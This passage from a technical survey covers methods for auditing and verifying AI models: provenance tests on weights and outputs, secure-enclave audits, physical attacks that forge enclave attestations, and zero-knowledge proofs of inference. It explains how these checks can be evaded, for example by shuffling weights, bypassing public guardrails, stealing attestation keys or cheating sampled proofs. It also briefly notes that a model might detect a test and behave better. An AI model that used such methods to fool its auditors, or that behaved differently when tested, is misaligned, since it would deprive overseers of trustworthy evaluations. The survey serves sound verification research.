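*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) compares the weights of two models. The null hypothesis is that their training started from separate sets of random numbers. Each layer of a model contains many small calculations, called units, which can be shuffled along with their connections without changing the model's answers. If two models are unrelated, there is no reason for the third unit in one to resemble the third unit in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but keeps them in the same order.

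The tester pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. Ten units can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, all equally likely if the models are unrelated, so the chance of a perfect match in order is less than one in three million. Real layers have thousands of units, and the tester can combine the results from many layers.

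Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 that were related. The p-values for the related pairs were below about $10^{-307}$, too small for the computer to represent. The method still worked on a model further trained on 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2.

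Someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues' second test uses two sets of weights whose units must be shuffled together, and checks whether both sets pair up the two models' units in the same way. It also works on models with different architectures, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make a smaller model. Its p-values have no mathematical guarantee, but they behaved as expected on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

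Neither test detects a model that learned from another model's outputs, because that model's training can start from new random weights. The tests therefore couldn't settle the suspicion that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude, even if outsiders had the weights of all three.

#### Tests through an interface

If the suspected copy is available only through an interface, the tester can look for traces of the original's training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. Developers normally shuffle their data, so an unrelated model should not assign higher probability to the later passages. The null hypothesis is that the suspected copy is independent of the original's training run, including the random order of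 its data.

The tester needs a record of the training order. For each of $n$ passages, the tester estimates the probability that the suspect model assigns to the text, often subtracting an unrelated model's estimate to correct for passages that any model would predict easily. The tester then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between these probabilities and the passages' positions in training. If the models are unrelated, $\rho\sqrt{n}$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution. A correlation of 0.01 is not statistically significant with 10,000 passages, where $\rho\sqrt{n}$ is 1, but with a million passages $\rho\sqrt{n}$ is 10 and the p-value is below $10^{-22}$.

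Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from two fully open families, Pythia and OLMo. The p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ for all but six. They also found strong evidence that one widely used Pythia model had been trained on a different version of the data than the one documented.

Running the test through a commercial interface would cost an estimated $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. That is cheap, but the estimate assumes eight million passages with seven one-token answers each, or 56 million requests. A host would probably notice that many requests, and its rate limits might make the test impossible. The test can work without token probabilities, but each request then provides weaker evidence.

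Simpler methods compare the two models' answers, but models trained separately on similar data can also give similar answers. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that one such method scored a Pythia model as 0.80 similar to an independently trained relative and only 0.77 similar to one of its fine-tuned copies. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the arbitrary thresholds in much of this work and proposes a method with statistical guarantees. *Stemma* (2026) limits the possible answers to a small set and looks for patterns of choices that copies inherit. It separated related from unrelated models better than earlier methods did and doesn't need the training order.

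### When the original weights are secret

Customers can check a reseller of a closed model by comparing its answers with those from the developer's official service, although they can't recompute the answers themselves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made this comparison for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. One service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave detectably different answers from OpenAI's on science and mathematics questions.

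*KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller a meaningful amount of money. It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, but that is too few to show that false alarms are rare. *AgentProv* (2026) tests models that use software tools by recording which tool they choose, and it rejected all 630 mismatched pairs it tested. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also tries to identify the substitute model and estimate what share of the answers came from it.

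These methods protect customers from resellers but not from the developer. If OpenAI changed a model on its own service, the official answers would change too. An auditor could detect such a change by saving a large set of answers during the audit and comparing later answers with them. But the audit would have to use the same system prompt and filters as the product, or the comparison would fail even if the model had not changed.

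| Test | What the tester needs | Who can run it for a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| File hash or signature | The model file and the published hash or signature | The developer, or an auditor with the file |
| Comparison of answers | Answers from a trusted copy | Customers, for resellers; an auditor with saved answers, for the developer's own service |
| Count of unusual answers | Weights of the claimed model | The developer, or an auditor with white-box access |
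| Recomputation | Weights, plus seeds or fingerprints from the host | The developer, or an auditor with white-box access |
| Comparison of weights | Weights of both models | Someone to whom both companies give access, perhaps under a court order |
| Training order | The original's training order and queries to the suspect | The original's developer, or someone it gives the order to |

When a developer runs a test itself, outsiders have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers reveal part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that others can repeat the test. But a dishonest developer could query a rival's model first and then invent an order that fits. Developers could rule this out by publishing a hash of the order before releasing their models. For recomputation, outsiders would need an auditor who has the weights, or a technical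 substitute such as hardware attestation or a zero-knowledge proof.

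## Running audits inside secure hardware enclaves

An auditor who tests a closed model usually has to show the developer the test questions. Questions sent through the developer's interface reach its servers as readable text and could end up in the next model's training data. The auditor could prevent this by running the model on its own machines, but the developer won't hand over the weights.

Developers can promise not to keep an evaluator's test questions, but even an honest developer might accidentally leak them into its training data. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just so it could keep its test questions secret.

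A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The developer and the auditor can both send it their secrets in encrypted form. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the result they agreed to share. Similarly, two millionaires could find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances if the program in the enclave reported only who had more and then deleted everything.

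### How an enclave proves what it is running

The chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, burns secret numbers into the chip, which derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so someone who copies the memory should get only scrambled data.

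But encryption doesn't tell the auditor what the program inside will do with the questions. The computer therefore measures the software as it loads. Each layer, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next one before handing over control. One common way to combine the hashes is

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i))$$

where $c_i$ is the code of layer $i$. If someone changes one layer, its hash changes, and so does every later value, including the final measurement.

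The chip puts this measurement into an attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three things to check before trusting an attestation. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, and the measurement must match the expected value. The attestation must also contain a random number the checker has just sent, or the operator could be replaying an old attestation. In the system that Trask, Messing and colleagues describe, the attestation also includes a public key made inside the enclave. The auditor encrypts the questions with that key, so only that enclave can read them.

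An auditor can interpret a measurement only if they know what code produces it. Ideally, the software is public and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, so one honest person who gets a different measurement can expose a substitution. The lowest layers, such as the chip's microcode, are secret, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that the chip's manufacturer and the company running the machine would have to collude to cheat, which is less likely than either one cheating alone. This argument is weaker if the same company makes the chip and runs the machine, or if the company running the machine can steal the chip's keys.

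### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol that covers both the audit and the later use of the model. The auditor first agrees on the audit code and questions with a regulator. The rest works as follows:

1. **Preparing the model.** If the full model $M$ is too large for the audit, the developer sends it in encrypted form to an enclave, which makes a quantised version $M_q$. The enclave signs an attestation containing the hashes of both, as evidence that one came from the other.
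2. **Loading.** A new enclave publishes an attestation with a fresh public key. The developer checks it and uploads the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the audit code and questions.
3. **Running the benchmark.** The enclave runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops malicious code from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The audit code returns one overall result, $R$.
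4. **Signing and publishing.** The enclave signs an attestation that ties $R$ to the hashes of the model, the audit code and the questions. It publishes both in a public log and shuts down.
5. **Serving customers.** The developer loads the model into another enclave, which has already downloaded the audit records from the log. If the model's hash doesn't match, the enclave shuts down.
6. **Checking an answer.** A user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a new attestation. This links the answer to the prompt, the model's hash and the audit result. If the model does something the audit should have caught, the user can show this record to a regulator.

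The last two steps give users of a closed model evidence that they are reaching the audited model. Without these steps, users have to infer this from samples of the model's answers. But the evidence covers only answers that come from the enclave, so a developer could serve some customers from the enclave and give others a different model.

If the auditor tested the quantised version $M_q$ and customers use $M$, the attestation proves that $M_q$ came from $M$, but not that the two behave alike.

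#### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues quantised Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits per weight and ran it in a prototype they built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies. The enclaves couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models, so the model ran on ordinary processors. The table compares the enclave with three set-ups without an enclave.

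| | Enclave, 4 cores | 4 cores | 8 cores | GPU, unquantised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one, but it needed a larger machine, which doubled the hourly price. Most of the extra cost came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for four CPU cores without an enclave. With the enclave, each token cost about 48 times as much as on a GPU.

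The prototype would also be slow for a large audit. A typical summary was 38 tokens long, so writing 500 of them would take almost three hours in the enclave, compared with about a minute and a half on the GPU. The differences in accuracy between the three quantised set-ups are small enough to be due to chance, so the enclave itself probably didn't affect the scores.

#### Enclaves on GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to reduce the overhead to about five times. A more recent survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), reports an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data as it passes between the main processor and the GPU, and a larger model presumably does more calculation for each piece of data transferred.

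Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces its own attestation, so an outsider has to check one attestation from the CPU and another from the GPU. On Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Audits of leading models need encrypted links because the models don't fit on one GPU. At one byte per weight, the weights alone of the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 would fill the memory of 20 H100s.

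Outsiders have had trouble examining Nvidia's design because parts of it are proprietary. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study, found that the design encrypts the main data but not always its metadata. For example, it encrypts the messages that the CPU sends to the GPU but not the details of the queue that holds them.

### Structured transparency and the first pilot

Much of the work on joint audits in enclaves comes from OpenMined, which develops PySyft, a program for running approved code on data that the person who wrote the code can't see. OpenMined bases its approach on structured transparency, a framework that Andrew Trask and colleagues proposed in 2020. The framework is meant to let people answer a specific question about secret data without learning everything else in the data.

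The framework separates several properties that people often group together as privacy or trust. Input privacy means someone can use data in a calculation without seeing them. Output privacy means whoever receives the result can't use it to work out the secret data. Input verification means checking that the data are what their owner says they are, and output verification means checking that the computer did the agreed calculation. The framework also covers who may change the rules.

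An enclave can provide input privacy, and its attestation helps with output verification. But if the audit code output the model's weights as its result, the enclave would sign and release them. Schnabl and colleagues limit this leakage by releasing only one overall result. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can reveal at most about 9 bits of information, while the weights of their quantised model take up about 32 billion bits. Releasing the model's full answers would reveal much more than a score.

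Input verification also needs evidence from outside the enclave, such as an earlier commitment by the developer. The enclave can hash the model it receives, but the hash alone doesn't show whether the developer sells that model or made it specially for the audit.

In 2024, OpenMined tried a joint evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how a researcher wrote the evaluation code using a mock model and mock data, as OpenMined had proposed for audits in general. Both organisations then approved the code before the enclave ran it. The enclave used an H100 GPU and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

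The test was very small and used no real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the evaluation and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing time.

The pilot left some of the hardest problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a closed developer would want to hide. OpenMined also used only one enclave, whereas in a cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal information about the model even if the hardware encrypted the messages. The participants found the technical details hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

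### Evaluations with real secrets

Google DeepMind announced the next step in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that the benchmarking group MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes these as the first evaluations of their kind in which both sides had real secrets to protect.

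The Gemini model was one of Google's smaller ones and more than a year old. It ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, inside an enclave that used Intel's TDX. Google provided the weights but couldn't see the prompts or answers, and AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself. Trask, Messing and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety. They also didn't measure the overhead, and their figure of less than 5% comes from Nvidia.

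Both sides may also want to keep their code secret, which is a problem if each has to approve the other's. The pilot's designers proposed letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. Those functions can do things like add numbers but can't send data out of the enclave, so an auditor could accept code it hasn't fully read.

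However, Gemini's software used Google's own functions as well as public ones, and the team decided that replacing Google's functions would take too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or limit it to the approved list, which it knew and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same measurement, because Google adds private signing keys during the build.

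Google, the company being audited, owned the machine, supplied code that AVERI couldn't inspect, and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. The arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, but AVERI still had to trust Google not to cheat. Google could quite easily fix part of this by having Intel verify the attestation instead, an option that *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced in June for customers of the same cloud service.

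Trask, Messing and colleagues think legal agreements and code review now delay these evaluations more than computing does. Development has also been expensive, and Good Ventures lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant to OpenMined for this work. The US government's CAISI is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers' models and other people's data.

Most large enclave deployments are meant to protect users' data from the company that runs the model rather than to support audits. Apple, for example, now runs part of Private Cloud Compute, its private AI service, in Google's cloud on Intel and Nvidia enclaves. A service that Google and MLCommons launched in August is closer to an audit. It is for testing medical models on patient records, and it hides the records from the developer and the model's code from the hospital (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch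 secure MedPerf tests*).

Deployments like these show that the technology can handle real products, but outsiders have checked only part of it. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service. The review excluded the AMD-based enclave platform that the service uses.

### Whether the code in the enclave is any good

An enclave can produce a valid attestation for a useless safety check. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this problem easy to see. The system was designed to let users confirm that an AI agent's developer runs the safety filter, or guardrail, that the developer advertises.

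The developer puts a public guardrail in an enclave, inside a public program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent stays secret. For each answer $r$ to a prompt $x$, the enclave signs an attestation containing the program's measurement and the hash of $x$ and $r$ together. A user can check that this guardrail ran and that nobody changed the answer afterwards.

Jin and colleagues tried to cheat by altering the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. Answers and guardrail checks took 25–38% longer in the enclave, and the attestation added a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.19 an hour, about 18 times as much as one that could run the agent without an enclave.

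But one of the two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in a test by Jin and colleagues, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. A user could therefore receive a harmful answer along with cryptographic proof that the guardrail checked it. The developer can also cause this deliberately by studying the public guardrail and designing an agent that gets past it. The researchers warn developers not to advertise the cryptographic proof as a guarantee of safety.

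In the experiments, the guardrail's model ran outside the enclave. The program sent the text to Llama Guard through another company's API. The attestation shows that the program made this request, but users still have to trust that company to run the real Llama Guard.

The attestation from an enclave audit proves only that a particular model got a particular score on a particular set of questions. The questions might be too easy, or the model might detect the test and behave better than usual. If the questions stay secret, the public can't judge them and has to rely on the auditor or the regulator. Bicakci makes a similar point about public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. An attestation can show an unsuccessful applicant that the agency used the model and scoring rules it had declared, but not that the score was fair.

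### Physical attacks on enclaves

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that break enclaves with cheap equipment. In each, the attacker inserts a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | They could watch memory traffic and extract a key that signs attestations |
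| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under 50 euros | They could redirect memory requests and reach protected data |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | They could extract signing keys on newer servers and forge Intel attestations |

These attacks exploit a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same memory location always looks the same after encryption, so someone watching the memory traffic can learn to recognise certain values without decrypting them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel's older design for personal computers didn't have this weakness. Intel gave up that protection when it raised the limit on encrypted enclave memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

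A stolen attestation key is worse than a single leak because it lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware", as the WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025). Chuang and colleagues took a key from an Intel machine that had every security update and used it to sign false attestations. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran programs without any protection, including a chat interface for a language model that still passed the checks.

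#### Who could carry them out

All three attacks require physical access to the server because the attacker has to insert a circuit board. TEE.fail also requires control of the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, lists data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for that attack, which it says leaves no trace.

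The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said its memory encryption gives limited protection against people with physical access, and declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as official vulnerabilities. It pointed to a setting on newer processors that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. After TEE.fail, Intel said its position had not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has also indicated it can't correct the encryption on current processors with an update.

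This position is reasonable for a hospital that rents an enclave from a large cloud company, which has little to gain from attacking its customer. It is much less reassuring in an audit, because the audited company often owns the machine. Its staff can open the server and control the operating system, so they already have the access that the attacks require.

A dishonest developer could steal a key, set up a fake enclave and read the auditor's questions. It could also sign false statements that its customers were using the audited model. It wouldn't need the manufacturer's help, so the argument that both companies would have to collude no longer holds. Chuang and colleagues extracted keys from Intel TDX by watching the memory traffic. Trask, Messing and colleagues used TDX in their pilot, so they overstate its protection when they write that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even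 by physically inspecting the memory.

Google would have been foolish to do this for a few test prompts, because its enclave customers would leave if they found out. A developer that runs models only in its own data centre would have less to lose. The temptation would be greater if the law required a passing score before release.

#### Ways to reduce the risk

The simplest remedy is to use a machine that belongs to neither side, in a data centre that both trust. Giving the machine to the auditor would reverse the problem, because the auditor could then attack the enclave to get the weights. Chuang and colleagues say that some operators have begun to check that an enclave is in a known data centre, or to accept only chips they know are in safe places. Intel suggests that owners identify their machines by the certificates they hold.

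Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several kinds of enclave. Suppose there are three kinds and an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each, independently of the others. If readers accept a result only when all three agree, the chance of a forgery is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001$$

or 0.1%. But the questions and weights are now in three places, and the attacker needs to break only one to steal them. The chance of that is

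$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$$

or 27%, compared with 10% for a single enclave. More enclaves therefore make the result more trustworthy and the secrets less safe. The calculation is also optimistic about forgery, because TEE.fail worked on both Intel's and AMD's processors, so the chances aren't independent. Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on trusted chips at all, but they are still far too slow for routine use on large models.

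### Enclaves for open-weight models

An auditor that downloads an open-weight model can keep its test questions from the developer without an enclave. An enclave could still help a small evaluator that rents GPUs and wants to hide the questions from the cloud company. The enclave's attestation would also give readers evidence that the published score came from the published weights.

People who use an open-weight model through someone else's service would benefit more. The serving step of Attestable Audits would work almost unchanged. The host would load the model into an enclave running public software, and the enclave would not start if the model's hash differed from the developer's. Users could then detect a cheaper substitute or a quantised copy without collecting hundreds of answers for a statistical test. A host that wanted to save money honestly could quantise the model in an enclave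 and publish the attestation linking the quantised version to the original.

Users could also check the system prompt if the host included it in the measured software. A host that wanted to keep its prompt secret could publish a cryptographic commitment to it, but users would then know only that the prompt hadn't changed. As long as the enclave stayed secure, the host couldn't read users' conversations.

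Open-weight models may be especially exposed to physical attacks, because anyone with a server can host them. Some networks of independent hosts let any machine join from any location if it presents a valid attestation, but Chuang and colleagues showed that such an attestation can be forged. Users are safer with a host whose machines are in a known data centre. They can also have someone recompute a sample of the answers, a check that doesn't depend on the host's hardware.

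## Zero-knowledge proofs about a hidden model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a secret model gave a particular answer. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without the model's weights, which an auditor would need to recompute the answer. The check works no matter who owned the machine that made the proof, whereas an enclave is little use if the server's owner can extract its keys. But making the proof takes much more computing power than producing the answer.

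### What the proof shows

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) gives the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant could prove that she qualifies without revealing her income. She is the prover, and the office that pays the benefit is the verifier. The public statement is that her income is below the limit. Her income is the witness, the secret information that makes the statement true. In practice, the proof would also have to tie her income to something like a signed tax record, because otherwise she could make up a number.

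For a model test, the developer is the prover and the statement is:

> I know weights $w$ with commitment $c$ such that model $w$ gives output $y$ on input $x$.

The verifier sees $c$, $x$ and $y$. The witness consists of the weights and the random number $r$ that the developer used in the commitment. The proof shows that

$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(w; r) \quad\text{and}\quad f_w(x) = y$$

where $f$ is the model's architecture, which is public in the simplest version. The commitment does the job of the tax record. Without it, the developer could build a useless model that gives $y$ on this one input, and the proof would still be valid.

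A zero-knowledge proof system needs three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The verifier still sees the output $y$, so zero knowledge doesn't stop anyone from training a copy of the model on its outputs.

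In the first proofs of this kind, the verifier sent random challenges and the prover responded. In most modern systems, the prover gets each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't choose a convenient one. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

### From a neural network to a proof

Proof systems do arithmetic in a finite field. The numbers run from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by $p$. If $p$ is 97, then $60 + 50$ is 13. The proofs depend on the fact that two different polynomials over a field can agree at only a few points.

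Models normally calculate with fractions, and chips differ slightly in how they round them. The developer therefore multiplies each weight by a scale and rounds the result to a whole number. With a scale of 128, a weight of 0.0312 becomes 4. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that uses the prime 2,130,706,433 and computes its matrix products with 8-bit whole numbers.

Keeping only remainders could let a prover cheat. If $p$ is 97, then 13 and 110 have the same remainder, so a prover could claim one when the right answer was the other. The designer has to show that no value in the calculation can grow large enough for this to happen. In a large model, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of Sable's prime, and some other sums can reach half of it.

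#### A dot product of two pairs of numbers

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, which consists of many dot products. Suppose the secret weights are 3 and 5 and the inputs are 2 and 4. The dot product is $3 \times 2 + 5 \times 4 = 26$. The prover can convince the verifier of this with a method called sum-check:

1. The prover draws a line through the weights, $w(t) = 3 + 2t$, which gives 3 at $t=0$ and 5 at $t=1$. The line through the inputs is $x(t) = 2 + 2t$.
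2. The prover multiplies the lines and sends the result, $g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t^2$.
3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$.
4. The verifier picks a random $t$, say 10, and calculates $g(10) = 506$, which is 21 when $p$ is 97.
5. The verifier calculates $x(10) = 22$, and the prover reveals that $w(10) = 23$. Since $23 \times 22 = 506$, the verifier accepts.

A prover claiming the answer was 27 would have to send a different polynomial in step 2, such as $6 + 11t + 4t^2$. At $t = 10$ this gives 516, which is 31 modulo $p = 97$, so the verifier would reject it. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so at most two of the 97 possible values of $t$ would let the false claim pass. Sable picks its challenges from about $2^{124}$ numbers rather than 97.

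In step 5, the prover also has to show that 23 comes from the committed weights. Proof systems do this with polynomial commitments, which let the prover reveal a polynomial's value at one point and prove that the value is right. A plain hash of the weight file can't do this, because the verifier would need the whole file to check it.

Sum-check isn't worth using for two pairs of numbers, but each round halves the length of the problem, so 4,096 pairs take 12 rounds. The verifier can also take a random combination of all the entries in a matrix product and check one sum instead of millions.

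The exchange above isn't zero-knowledge, because a verifier who knows $x(t)$ can divide $g(t)$ by it to get $3 + 2t$, which reveals both weights. A zero-knowledge system prevents this by masking its messages with random numbers. Sable doesn't mask its messages, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

#### Lookup tables and layers

Between matrix products, a model applies functions that are awkward to build from addition and multiplication. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero. The proof system can use a table that pairs every allowed input with its output, such as $(-3, 0)$ or $(5, 5)$. The prover then shows that each pair it used is in the table. For 8-bit inputs, ReLU needs only 256 rows. Sable's single table has about 67 million rows because it also covers other functions and checks that numbers stay within their limits.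 Running 16,384 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 700 billion lookups.

The proof must also show that each layer's output is the next layer's input. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, which lets many machines work in parallel. Sable works backwards from the model's output to its input and holds only one layer's values at a time, because the values for all layers wouldn't fit in a GPU's memory.

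### The model in the proof and the model in use

Rounding a model to whole numbers can change its output. When Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on a standard set of Wikipedia text, their most likely next tokens matched only 86.3% of the time. In a long answer, a single different token can change everything after it. The effect on test scores may still be small. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

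FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026 with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, has the same problem. According to Solberg, FlashProve's whole-number model picked a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

To get a proof about the product, an evaluator therefore has to test the whole-number version, and the developer has to serve that version to customers. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that companies won't want to replace their normal serving software. If a company keeps the original model, it will sometimes be unable to prove an honest answer, because the whole-number version would have chosen another token. These failures depend on the model's hidden activations, so an outsider who records the failures could learn something about the model.

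Song proposes committing to the model as the company actually runs it and allowing each step a small rounding error. To save work, the prover records the whole calculation and proves only randomly chosen pieces. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss it is

$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

When half the work is wrong, 105 checks all miss the errors with probability $2^{-105}$. Such a small probability is useful because the prover generates the challenges itself and can secretly retry until it gets a set that misses the errors. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success would be only about $2^{-41}$.

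Song runs three sets of these checks, 315 in all, which still lets a provider cheat on just under half of the work in every answer without breaking the guarantee. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, make more than half of the work incorrect. Lowering the limit to 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is also far from ready for large models. A proof with 153 checks for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a GPU.

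### From single answers to a certified score

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer can combine proofs of individual answers into a proof of a benchmark score. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that anyone can check without communicating with the prover.

The developer first publishes a commitment $c$ to its weights. It then runs the model on every question $x_i$ in a public test and makes a proof $\pi_i$ that the committed model gave the answer $y_i$. The certificate contains all the answers and proofs. A reader checks that every proof is valid and refers to the same $c$, then compares the answers with the correct ones, $a_i$:

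$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of questions with } y_i = a_i}{n}$$

The developer can't leave out the questions its model got wrong, because the reader knows how many there should be. It also can't use a different model for the hard questions. A customer who later receives an answer with a proof for the same $c$ knows that the answer came from the model with the certified score.

Zero-knowledge proofs of a hidden model's test score work best when a simple program can mark the answers, as with multiple-choice questions. If a second model marks essays, readers also need a proof of that model's work, or they have to trust whoever ran it.

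Zero knowledge hides the developer's weights from the auditor, but the developer sees every question because it has to run the model on them. An auditor who wants to reuse secret questions, for example about biological weapons, would still need an enclave or a copy of the model.

### The cost of a proof

In 2024, zkLLM could prove a run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a time of 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B. The *zkGPT* system (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took about 22 seconds on a CPU, but for GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered zero-knowledge proofs infeasible for large models (*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*).

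Since November, FlashProve has been able to prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU, which is more than 5,000 times as fast, although the earlier proof may have used different hardware.

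| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Model | Llama-2-7B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Time to make a proof | 388 s | 9.3 s for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | Not available | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
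| Time to check | 2.4 s | 17–21 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

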